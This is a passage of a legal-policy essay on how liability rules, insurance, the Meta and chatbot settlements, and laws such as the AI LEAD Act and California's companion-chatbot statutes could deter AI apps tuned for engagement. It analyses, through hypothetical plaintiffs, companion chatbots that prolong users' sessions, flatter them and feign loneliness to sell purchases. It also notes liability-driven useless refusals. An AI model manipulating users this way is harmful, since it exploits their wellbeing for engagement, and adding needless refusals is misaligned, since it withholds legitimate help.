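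The model assumes that companies obey the standard, but whether they do depends on the consequences of disobeying it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that California's S.B. 53, a law that requires large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards, caps financial penalties at $1 million. A $1 million penalty would deter a company with $40 million a year at stake no better than a small damages award would.

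### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

The best-known proposals for using damages to make AI safer concern catastrophes. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who summarises his proposal in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, sees two gaps in current law. A victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, which may be impossible when nobody knows how to make a system safe. The worst accidents would also cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he argues that a company has no financial reason to care how much worse an accident might be once the damages would bankrupt it.

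Weil would close the first gap by applying strict liability to advanced AI, as courts already do to blasting with dynamite. He would close the second by using punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for the catastrophes they risked. Suppose an AI agent carries out a cyberattack that does $5 million of damage, and the flaw behind it had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $1 billion, and Weil would add punitive damages to reflect it, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make this change, and that they could also require developers to carry insurance.

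Little of this applies directly to Nora's or Victor's case. The rule for dynamite covers activities with a highly significant risk of physical harm. In their cases the company could usually afford to pay, and the main problem is that too few victims make it do so. The ordinary 1/p multiplier addresses that problem and doesn't depend on a risk of catastrophe.

One of Weil's conditions does apply here. He would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. In a case about a companion app, the smaller harm might be the few diagnosed illnesses that victims can prove, and the larger one the lost sleep and neglected friendships that nobody sues over. Extra damages would help all the other users if the developer's cheapest response to lawsuits is to stop rewarding session length, but would do little for them if it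 is to block conversations that mention suicide.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also writes mainly about serious physical risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but prefers negligence to strict liability. He argues that a negligence rule lets courts weigh a model's benefits to people other than its developer. It also gives a company that could not pay for an accident some reason to be careful, because care may let it avoid liability entirely. That would apply to the start-up with $3 million, which under strict liability would lose everything whether or not it had been careful.

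Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree about whether negligence law can address the decision to release a risky system at all. Weil argues that it examines how carefully a company carries on an activity, not whether the company should be doing it. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it negligent to sell a product too dangerous for anyone to use. This dispute matters much less for engagement optimisation. Drivers normally decide how far they drive, but a developer that tunes an app for session length has itself chosen to increase how much people use it, and a jury can judge that choice like any other design decision.

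Ramakrishnan pays more attention than Weil to non-physical harm. He describes a "remedial black hole" in negligence law. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, she cannot recover damages under existing doctrine because her loss is purely economic. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release systems whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Alternatively, the duty could cover behaviour that violates people's clear expectations of safety. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing severe distress, partly because it might make developers liable for retiring a model that users love, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

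The first version of his duty would help Victor only if the companion's claims of loneliness amounted to fraud. It would do little for Nora, since a human friend who grew warmer at bedtime would commit no tort. The version based on safety expectations would help her more, if she could show that people expect an artificial friend to let them go to bed. Systems that pursue proxy goals often cause harm through behaviour that would be innocent in a person but becomes harmful because the system repeats it every night to whoever responds.

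He also notes that courts often relax the proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of harm more likely, and that harm then occurs, a jury may infer that the act caused it. If judges extended this reasoning to mental illness, more victims would recover damages, and the developer's expected liability would rise in proportion. He also cites empirical studies finding that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than paying damages does. If internal documents released in a lawsuit cost the developer $40 million in lost customers, that loss would matter far more than its $2 million in damages. But unless the bad publicity is about the goal, the company can repair its reputation without changing the goal.

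### What insurers add

Shavell explains why liability insurance need not remove a developer's reason to take care. An insurer that can see how careful its customers are will charge careless ones more, so the premium replaces the threat of damages. If it can't see this, it will usually offer only partial cover, which leaves the customer with some of the risk and some reason to take care. An insurer could ask a developer how heavily its training rewards session length, but it has no long record of claims to help it set a premium based on the answer.

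Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes how insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. That precaution was easier to specify and check than a training goal is. Liability has to come before insurance, according to comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). A company that owes victims nothing has little reason to insure itself against their claims.

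For now, many insurers are leaving the market. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report from April that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The paper describes insurance as "regulating by withdrawal". Developers are still liable for damage their policies exclude, so a large developer that can pay its own damages has at least as much reason to be careful as before. A small one may close, or continue without insurance and leave its victims unpaid.

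Insurance can also affect what plaintiffs allege. Henson observes that plaintiffs often write their complaints to fit the defendant's policy, and that standard policies exclude intentional misconduct. A plaintiff who wants an insurer to pay therefore has a reason to call the developer's choice to optimise session length careless rather than deliberate, which weakens her case for punitive damages.

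Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that broad strict liability would make customers pay twice, once for their health insurance and again through higher prices that cover the company's liability. This is a reasonable objection to making the app's developer pay for therapy that Nora's health insurer already covers. It doesn't apply to Victor's spending or Paul's humiliation, because ordinary insurance policies don't cover either.

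### Lotteries, withdrawn services and unasked questions

Critics compare jury verdicts to a lottery. Some luck is compatible with the model, because a company that faces thousands of claims responds to the average. But the incentive to change a goal depends on the difference between what the company expects to pay with it and without it. If juries are so erratic that a developer expects to pay $20 million when it optimises session length and $17 million when it optimises a safer goal, lawsuits give it only a $3 million reason to change. Uncertainty can also make a developer too cautious, so that it adds useless warnings and refusals for fear that a court will wrongly find it negligent. Test trials reduce this problem by showing both sides which features juries object to.

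Companies may also withdraw services that do more good than harm. Suppose a free companion app gives its users comfort worth $90 million a year, does $40 million of harm and earns its developer $30 million. Under full strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million a year and close the app. This is a good argument for a negligence rule, which lets a court take the users' comfort into account. The argument is weaker when the developer could keep the app and change its goal, as in the table, where the two smaller changes prevent 85 percent of the harm while giving up 40 percent of the extra revenue.

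More worryingly, the threat of damages may discourage internal research. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that studies its product's risks gives plaintiffs evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew. Suppose the developer in the table commissions a study that confirms the harm. More victims can now prove their cases, so the share who recover rises from 2 to 10 percent, and proof that managers knew makes punitive damages available at nine times compensatory damages. Expected liability rises from $2 million to $100 million. That happens to equal the full harm, so the developer would now make the two changes, at a total cost of $31 million a year. Without the study it would have paid $2 million, so it saves $29 million a year by not doing the research.

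Strict liability would only partly solve this problem, since victims would still need evidence of causation and proof of knowledge would still raise the award. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a developer loses a suit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. In the example, that would make ignorance more expensive, but only if victims could win without the study. He doubts that any such change would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks in advance.

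Ball (2025) is more sceptical of tort law in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He would protect developers from tort suits over users' misuse if the developers accept certification by private bodies that the government oversees. His plan leaves consumer and civil rights law in place. Nora would also lose little under it, because she did not misuse the app.

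### Liability is a proxy too

Expected damages are a measurable proxy for harm, so a company can minimise them without making anyone better off. It could delete chat logs sooner, settle early on confidential terms, or teach a chatbot to avoid sentences that would look bad in court while it continues to prolong conversations. It could close the accounts of users who mention a diagnosis, since they are the most likely to sue, and leave them without support. Weil concedes a version of this problem, in which a developer might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits but do little about the risk of catastrophe that those accidents indicate. He calls it a "Goodhart problem", after the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

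Larger damages strengthen a developer's incentive to keep victims from recovering damages as well as its incentive to reduce harm. When claimants recover only their losses, a developer that halves the share of victims who recover damages, from 2 percent to 1, saves $1 million a year. With a multiplier of 50, the same reduction saves $50 million, more than the developer would lose by dropping session length. A higher multiplier strengthens the pursuit of whatever the measure rewards, as a higher β does in the training formula of Shapira and colleagues.

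Defenders of liability can answer that regulators also use proxies, such as the number of warnings on a screen or tests passed before release, and that companies learn to satisfy those. Damages have an advantage over a fixed checklist because the people measuring the harm adapt. If a developer removes the sentences that lost it the last case, lawyers can look for users harmed in other ways, and they earn more if they find them. Courts can also punish the crudest evasions, for example by letting a jury assume that records a company deliberately destroyed to keep them from plaintiffs would have hurt its case. These answers are fairly persuasive for serious illness, where somebody has a reason to keep looking, but much less so for an hour of lost sleep a night, which no lawyer would take on for one client.

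A developer that wanted to reduce the harm itself would need a good measure of whether its app improves users' lives. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, acknowledges that liability alone does not solve the problem of funding safety research that also benefits other companies. Developing a reliable measure of well-being would be research of this kind, because one developer would pay for years of trials and its competitors could use the measure for free once it published the results.

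## What have lawsuits made companies change?

The largest settlement over engagement optimisation came in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California. Four states were arguing to a jury that Facebook and Instagram induced compulsive use in teenagers, that Meta had misled the public about the risks, and that it had collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. On 26 August 2026, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the four states had sought roughly $200 billion and that Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement as a consent judgment.

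### The money

Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, reports that Meta must pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years. The total rises to $17.1 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night blocks and age checks and make payments of their own.

This condition addresses a real problem, because a company that gives up teenagers' time while its rivals keep competing for it may lose users without making them any safer. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". But the condition also gives the states a $5 billion incentive to press Meta's rivals to accept the same terms, even if better ones are available. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the payment a bounty and has found no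 precedent for it. A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle, so Alabama gains from other states' settlements whether or not their terms are good.

Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) calculates that $17 billion over ten years would cost Meta roughly ten days of profit a year. The guaranteed sum alone would cost about seven days. The immediate effect on Meta's accounts was larger because it recorded a $9.89 billion charge in a single quarter. Its operating profit fell 37 percent that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), but would have risen without the charge.

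Total profit indicates what Meta can afford to pay, but revenue from teenagers is a better measure of what it gains by keeping them online. Raffoul, Ward and colleagues (2023) estimated that Instagram earned about $4 billion in 2022 from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, or 30 percent of that revenue. The cost is substantial, and other companies may take it as a warning. But Meta owes the same amount however long teenagers spend on its apps, so the payments give it no reason to do more than the agreement requires.

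### What changes for teenagers, and what doesn't

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a new time limit and night block for users under 18, which only a parent can lift. Both become stricter if other platforms agree to similar terms, and they would also last longer, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*.

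| | Meta alone | If rivals agree |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, Facebook and Instagram combined | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long the limits last | 5 years | up to 10 years |

Meta must also hide the number of likes, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and silence notifications at night and during school hours. It must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. In 2024, Instagram had already started reminding teenagers to leave after an hour, but they could ignore the reminder.

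An independent auditor will check compliance for five years. California's attorney general says the auditor will have "expansive access" to information, report regularly and be able to take concerns directly to the states. The auditor sets or approves the methods for measuring compliance. The public will see only summaries without confidential material. Under its terms, the judgment sets no standard of care and gives private people no right to enforce it. A teenager who became ill could not sue Meta for breaking the two-hour limit, and would struggle to use the limit as proof of what a reasonable company does.

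Meta has to offer teenagers a chronological feed and remind them of it four times a year, but the feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement stays on by default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, objects that Meta has offered a chronological feed in the European Union for years without any measurable improvement in young people's satisfaction or well-being. Internal Meta data showed that fewer than 2 percent of young users adopted some optional safety tools, and fewer than 1 percent of those in the United States were enrolled in parental supervision. These figures are a strong argument against relying on an optional feed, but they are encouraging for the time limit, because few parents are likely to use the controls to lift it.

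The limit also weakens Meta's reason to maximise time spent, but only for heavy users. Better ranking cannot keep a girl scrolling past two hours if she would otherwise scroll for three, but Meta still earns money from each extra minute spent by a girl who would otherwise stop at 40 minutes.

The attorneys general present the multistate settlement as a fundamental change. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who had won his own case earlier that month, called it weaker than his state's result, according to Fortune (2026). The multistate settlement has a stricter time limit, at two hours a day compared with about three in New Mexico, but only the New Mexico order restricts Meta's AI chatbots. The Center for Digital Democracy, which campaigns on digital privacy, welcomes the new protections but complains that Meta can remove like counts without removing "the reason it built them".

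Calvert also lists the opposite criticism, that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. A company can agree to terms that a legislature could not impose, so the constitutional objection that stopped Judge Biedscheid from changing Meta's algorithms in New Mexico was a much smaller obstacle here. The states could have bargained for a different ranking goal, but they either didn't insist on one or couldn't get it.

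### The settlement that did alter an algorithm

Four years earlier, Meta had agreed to change how its algorithm distributed housing adverts. An advertiser chooses a target audience, and Meta's system then decides which of those people see the advert, partly by predicting who will respond. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook, all with the same target audience. The adverts for supermarket cashiers still reached an audience that was 85 percent women. A private settlement in 2019 had limited advertisers' targeting options, but this does not correct a skew introduced by the delivery system.

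The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who were shown a housing advert with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who see more adverts are given more weight in the eligible audience. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and neighbourhoods, but uses both only in aggregate. In the design that Meta published, the system adjusts the advert's bids for later viewings to bring the mix of sex and estimated race among people shown the advert closer to that of the eligible audience.

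If e is a group's share of the eligible audience and a is its share of the advert's viewings, the variance is

½ × Σ |a − e|,

where the sum covers all the groups. Suppose an eligible audience is half men and half women, but men account for 620 of the advert's 1,000 viewings. The variance is ½ × (12 + 12) = 12 percent. In January 2023, the Justice Department announced the targets. By the end of that year, the variance had to be 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of the housing adverts covered when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race.

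The settlement gave the government unusual leverage. If the two sides had not agreed on targets by December 2022, it would have lapsed and the government could have gone back to court. The government gave up its claims only when the system went live. An outside reviewer, paid by Meta, had to verify the results every four months, and two failures in a row could bring the dispute before a judge. The civil penalty was $115,054. The states later obtained about 100,000 times as much money from Meta but did not change its ranking goal.

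Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with real adverts in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers also found weaknesses in the targets. In the example above, Meta could meet the 10 percent limit by cutting men's views from 620 to 570, without showing the advert to any more women. The target was carefully negotiated but still a proxy, because it measured equality between groups rather than access to housing. Imana, Shen and colleagues designed an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the fault lay in Meta's method and the terms that allowed it, not in the attempt to regulate delivery.

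The four-year agreement ended in June 2026, and nothing in it required Meta to keep running the system or reporting on it after that. Meta may have its own reasons to keep the system, since it said in 2022 that it would use the same method for job and credit adverts, which the agreement did not require. If Meta drops the system, outsiders will struggle to notice. A successor agreement looks unlikely while the federal government is abandoning disparate impact.

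This settlement could require changes to the algorithm because housing law defines a wrong that engineers can measure. Meta's logs record who saw an advert, so a judge can check the results against a numerical limit. The logs don't record whether an evening on Instagram left a teenager better off. The system only constrained Meta's original goal, since the company could still favour the people most likely to respond, within the permitted variance. A similar constraint on a feed might limit how often teenagers see posts they later say they regret watching, though this would require surveying them.

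### Did lawsuits change the chatbots?

Chatbot companies have changed their products repeatedly since families began to sue. Character Technologies announced new safety measures in October 2024, on the day Megan Garcia's suit became public. Two Texas families sued in December, and within days the company described a separate model for users under 18. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar minors from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November.

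Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. A week later, the company promised parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In February 2026, with several suits pending over GPT-4o, OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT.

These changes followed the lawsuits, but the companies also came under other pressure in the same weeks. In September 2025, the FTC demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character Technologies announced its own ban. News coverage of a death can also prompt a lawsuit, an investigation and a product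 change at the same time, without the lawsuit causing the change.

Some important changes came without a suit. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update of April 2025 because users complained. It replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 about three weeks before the Raines sued, although it then restored GPT-4o for paying users who missed it. But a company may act to prevent a suit it expects, and OpenAI's lawyers certainly knew about *Garcia*. Comparing dates alone would therefore understate the effect of litigation in some cases and overstate it in others.

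Better evidence would come from comparing companies that faced suits with similar companies that did not, or from internal documents explaining a decision. Where a company makes a change can also help show the cause. If Meta introduces a safeguard only in New Mexico, the court order there is almost certainly the reason. Gizmodo reports that Meta extended its restrictions for teenagers worldwide after two major lawsuits, but also while support for social media bans was growing abroad. An American verdict is not an obvious reason to change the product in countries where it has no force.

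The link between lawsuits and company changes is much clearer for the multistate settlement, since Meta signed it in the middle of a trial. But *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer, who heads the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributed the settlement to pending legislation in California as well as the trial evidence and the prospect of paying.

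Most of the chatbot changes, whatever caused them, would not help Nora, because she is an adult and they limit who can talk to a chatbot or let parents supervise their children's use. Character Technologies could bar every minor and still reward its models for keeping adults talking. Retiring a model removes whatever its training instilled, but whether the same behaviour returns depends only on how its successor is trained.

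### What happened with cigarettes and medicines

In 1998, the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also agreed to stop using cartoon characters, billboards and other advertising that appealed to children. The share of American high school seniors who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.5 percent in 1997 to 24.4 percent in 2003, according to the Monitoring the Future survey.

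Higher prices probably explain a good part of the fall. The companies' payments depended on how many cigarettes they sold, and the leading manufacturers raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately. State taxes and anti-smoking campaigns contributed too, so nobody can attribute the whole decline to the settlement. The companies also adapted by spending more on advertising and promotion, from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, according to the FTC. Most of the 2003 total went on discounts that partly offset the price rises.

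Little of this mechanism applies to a social media feed. Teenagers pay nothing to use Instagram, so Meta cannot pass the cost on to them in a way that reduces their use. Cigarette companies also owed less when they sold fewer cigarettes, whereas Meta's guaranteed payments do not fall when teenagers spend less time online. The states could have copied the tobacco formula more closely by linking the payments to the hours teenagers spend on the apps.

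In *O'Gilvie v. International Playtex* (1987), a judge used punitive damages to get a medical product withdrawn. A woman had died of toxic shock syndrome after using Playtex's super-absorbent tampons, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. The trial judge offered to reduce the award if Playtex took the product off the market. The company did so, and he cut the award to $1.35 million. An appeals court restored the full amount. The offer got a dangerous product off the market quickly, but companies have less reason to fix a product early if they expect lower damages for fixing it after a verdict.

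Lawsuits can also drive a safe product off the market. Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, in 1983 because of the cost of defending claims that it caused birth defects. Studies did not support those claims. After the drug was withdrawn, the rate of birth defects did not fall, and more pregnant women went to hospital with severe vomiting. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the same combination of ingredients again. This is a reason to require good evidence of causation before pressing a developer to withdraw a companion app, especially as some lonely users seem to benefit from one.

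### Which orders are worth asking for?

In *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), Chapman, Cooper and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 past remedies, including FTC orders, civil rights settlements and public health cases. They conclude that money alone seldom changes entrenched conduct, particularly when a company can pay out of continuing profits. They recommend combining payments with orders about design, tools for users, and changes to how the company makes decisions.

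According to the review, two common remedies may underperform: employee training on its own, and asking users to consent to targeted uses or sharing of their data. Both leave the company's incentives unchanged, and the second also relies on users reading a request that the company has reason to word in its own favour. The housing settlement also required training, but combined it with numerical targets and an outside reviewer.

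Among the recommendations that bear directly on proxy goals, Chapman and colleagues want courts to require companies to align their internal goals with the purpose of the order. They also favour user surveys run by an independent body, and universal holdouts, which apply the holdout method to all of a company's new features at once. Such an order would produce the evidence about users' health that Nora's lawyers could not find in the company's files. The developer would then find it harder to claim that longer sessions were good for people, though the order would not specify what to maximise.

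The review combines past orders with interviews and discussions among lawyers, researchers and officials. These sources help show which terms are practical and enforceable, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm each term prevents, because courts do not assign remedies at random and often impose several at once. Some co-authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs in chatbot suits and so has a stake in stronger remedies.

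Chapman and colleagues also recommend deletion and disgorgement where a company obtained data unlawfully. Disgorgement normally means giving up profits from a wrong, but for an AI developer it can mean destroying a model trained on the data. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it used facial recognition and had kept their photos after they closed their accounts. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and had to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

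Deleting a model can cost a company far more than a fine because it has to train a replacement. It also takes away the advantage the company gained by breaking the law, which the company would keep if it deleted only the original data. The court has to define carefully which models the order covers, because a developer may have used the model's answers to train a second one, which could keep much of the same behaviour. If other plaintiffs have claims pending, the court also needs to preserve a sealed copy, or the order would destroy their best evidence. Users can also suffer from losing a model, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

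Deletion is an awkward remedy for a harmful training goal. The FTC's orders depended on how the companies had obtained their data, and a developer can train a manipulative companion entirely on lawfully collected data. If the company behind Nora's app had used her conversations without permission, a court might order it to destroy the resulting model. The company could then train a new model on other people's conversations, with their consent, and again reward it for session length.

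## Would a dedicated liability regime do better?

Judges have to fit Nora's complaint into claims that earlier judges developed in cases about exploding bottles and careless doctors. A legislature can instead decide for itself which harms count, who may sue, and whether a training goal can be a defect. One bill of this kind, the AI LEAD Act, is before Congress. California has passed two laws on companion chatbots, SB 243 and Adam's Law, as well as AB 316, which takes one defence away from anyone who develops or uses AI. Legal scholars have proposed a duty of loyalty, under which a company must put its users' interests before its own. Legislators could also create a fund that pays victims without proof of fault.

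| Measure | Non-physical harm it covers | What someone must prove | Who may claim | Does it reach the training goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (a bill) | Distress, lost money, damaged reputation, distorted behaviour | A careless or defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise, and causation | Individuals, classes, attorneys general | Yes |
| SB 243 | Any "injury in fact" | Breach of a listed duty, and causation | Anyone the breach injures | No |
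| Adam's Law | Any actual harm, with thresholds for distress and lost money | Breach of a listed duty, and causation | Children and their parents; public prosecutors for penalties | Only through limits on features and replies |
| AB 316 | Whatever existing law covers | Same as before | Same as before | No |
| Duty of loyalty | Depends on the statute | That the company put its own interests first | Depends on the statute | Yes |
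| No-fault fund | Whatever its list includes | A listed harm linked to the product | Victims apply to the fund | Only if developers' payments depend on the goal |

### The AI LEAD Act

US senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025. It treats AI systems as products, which would settle whether Nora's app is one. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", emotional distress, and "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Nora's depression, the damage to Paul's reputation and Victor's loss of 4,000 dollars would all qualify. The definition doesn't mention discrimination, but Amina's extra interest is a financial injury, so she could sue over it without comparing her ethnic group with others.

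The clause on distorted behaviour could give American law its first general claim for manipulation, but its wording is ambiguous. A court could apply "highly offensive" to both distress and distorted behaviour, which would exclude many claims, or only to distorted behaviour, which would make any distress a possible basis for a claim.

The bill clearly covers the training goal. Its definition of design includes "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning", as well as unexpected behaviours that appear in the system. A plaintiff who claims careless design must identify a reasonable alternative unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill also creates strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products, but does not make clear whether that claim also requires an alternative design.

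A dedicated regime would do much less about causation. A court could infer that a defect caused the harm if harm of that kind ordinarily results from such defects. That might help someone whose AI agent emptied her bank account, but it is less likely to help someone who became depressed while using a companion app, because depression is common among people who have never used one. If Nora could show only a 4.8 percent probability that the proxy goal made her ill, she would still lose.

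The ban on terms that waive a user's rights or close off a forum may be the most valuable part for Victor, because it would probably let him avoid arbitration and join a class action. Only Congress can reliably provide this protection, since *Concepcion* largely prevents the states from doing so. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, he would have four years to sue from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

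Defence lawyers dislike the bill. Bexis (2025), on a blog about drug and medical device litigation, criticises its "nontraditional harms" and a rule that a product is defective if it breaks a relevant safety law. The new EU directive only presumes a defect in that case. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), objects that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it passed. That is a fair complaint about strict liability, since a developer could not have planned for a rule that did not exist. The firm also doubts that anyone can identify a defect "at the time of sale" in a system that keeps learning. This objection is weaker for claims about a proxy goal, because the developer chose the goal before releasing the system.

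The bill's breadth is a more serious problem. It covers any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)" to help people make decisions, so it might include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. A shopkeeper who ordered too much stock because of the forecast could sue over her lost money, and the seller could not offer a lower price in exchange for unreasonably limiting its liability. The judges in *Seely* left such claims to contract law. Congress could keep the benefit for Victor by allowing claims for financial injury only from consumers whom a company has misled or manipulated.

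The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. In Illinois, State Senator Rachel Ventura introduced a similar bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), in February.

### What California has enacted

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because a companion chatbot's operator broke this law can claim their actual loss or 1,000 dollars per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. A user who lost 30 dollars could therefore afford to sue.

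But the operator has few duties to break. It must tell users that they are talking to AI if they might otherwise think it was human, and it must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. It must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep sexual material from them. Early drafts of the bill also required regular third-party audits, as Legiplex shows, and reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging greater engagement. Legislators removed both requirements, so the company can tune Nora's app for session length without breaking SB 243.

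"Per violation" is also ambiguous. Suppose a 15-year-old talked to the app for five hours a night on 240 nights, and it never reminded him to take a break. The minimum is $1,000 if the whole period is one violation, but $240,000 if each night counts separately. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, adds that companies may not know whether the law covers a general-purpose chatbot.

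California replaced the duties to minors less than a year after it enacted them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which requires operators to assess the risk of four kinds of harm to children:

- "Reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm".
- Severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child".
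- Highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy.
- Unlawful discrimination.

The list includes some harms of each non-physical kind, but not damage to reputation. The law also describes Nora's and Victor's complaints with surprising precision. An operator must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship, or flattering a child excessively. By default, a child may use the chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day.

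These rules limit features and replies but don't prohibit the goal behind them. A developer could keep rewarding session length while filtering out forbidden messages, and training would then favour whatever else held a child's attention. The time limits, like those in Meta's settlement, would do more to weaken the incentive.

A child can sue over actual harm, but financial harm must exceed 1,000 dollars and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Unlike SB 243, the new law sets no minimum award. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to 5,000 dollars per affected child for a negligent violation and 15,000 for an intentional one. The repeal of the old duties seems to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the main new duties begin on 1 July, so minors would have neither for six months.

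Adults benefit only indirectly. An operator that does not establish its users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children, so Nora might get the one-hour limit. She could not sue if the operator ignored it, because only children and their parents have a private claim.

AB 316, now Civil Code section 1714.46, bars a defendant from arguing that AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company could not excuse the bedtime messages by saying that the model had invented them without instructions. It could still argue that it did not foresee them or that they did not cause Nora's depression. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition adds little to a negligence claim, since Californians were already responsible for injuries they caused through lack of ordinary care.

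### A duty of loyalty

A trustee who invests someone's savings may not choose the fund that pays the trustee the best commission. The law professor Jack Balkin argues that companies holding people's personal data should owe them similar duties, and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have developed the idea into a general duty of loyalty. This duty fits proxy goals better than the other designs do. A company that rewarded session length while knowing that it harmed users would breach the duty, even if no single message was wrong. Amina could also argue that the duty required the company behind the app to show her the cheapest loan she qualified for.

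The remedy could avoid the hardest problem of proof, which is showing whom the app harmed. A disloyal trustee generally has to give up the profit even if the beneficiary lost nothing. If a court applied this rule to a developer that earned an extra $40 million a year by tuning its app for session length, the court could take that money without deciding whose depression the app had caused. The court would still have to separate revenue due to disloyalty from revenue due to conversations users valued. A/B tests could help with this, since they measure revenue much better than illness.

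In 2019 Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests conflict with those of users. A statute could resolve the formal conflict, because directors have no duty to make money by breaking the law. The practical conflict is harder to resolve, because a service funded by advertising profits from every minute of attention. Judges would have to decide how much self-interest to allow, and whether Nora's interests are what she wants at midnight or the next morning. If they accepted her click on "I agree" as consent, the duty would achieve very little. Either way, the duty would not help Paul, because he never used the app.

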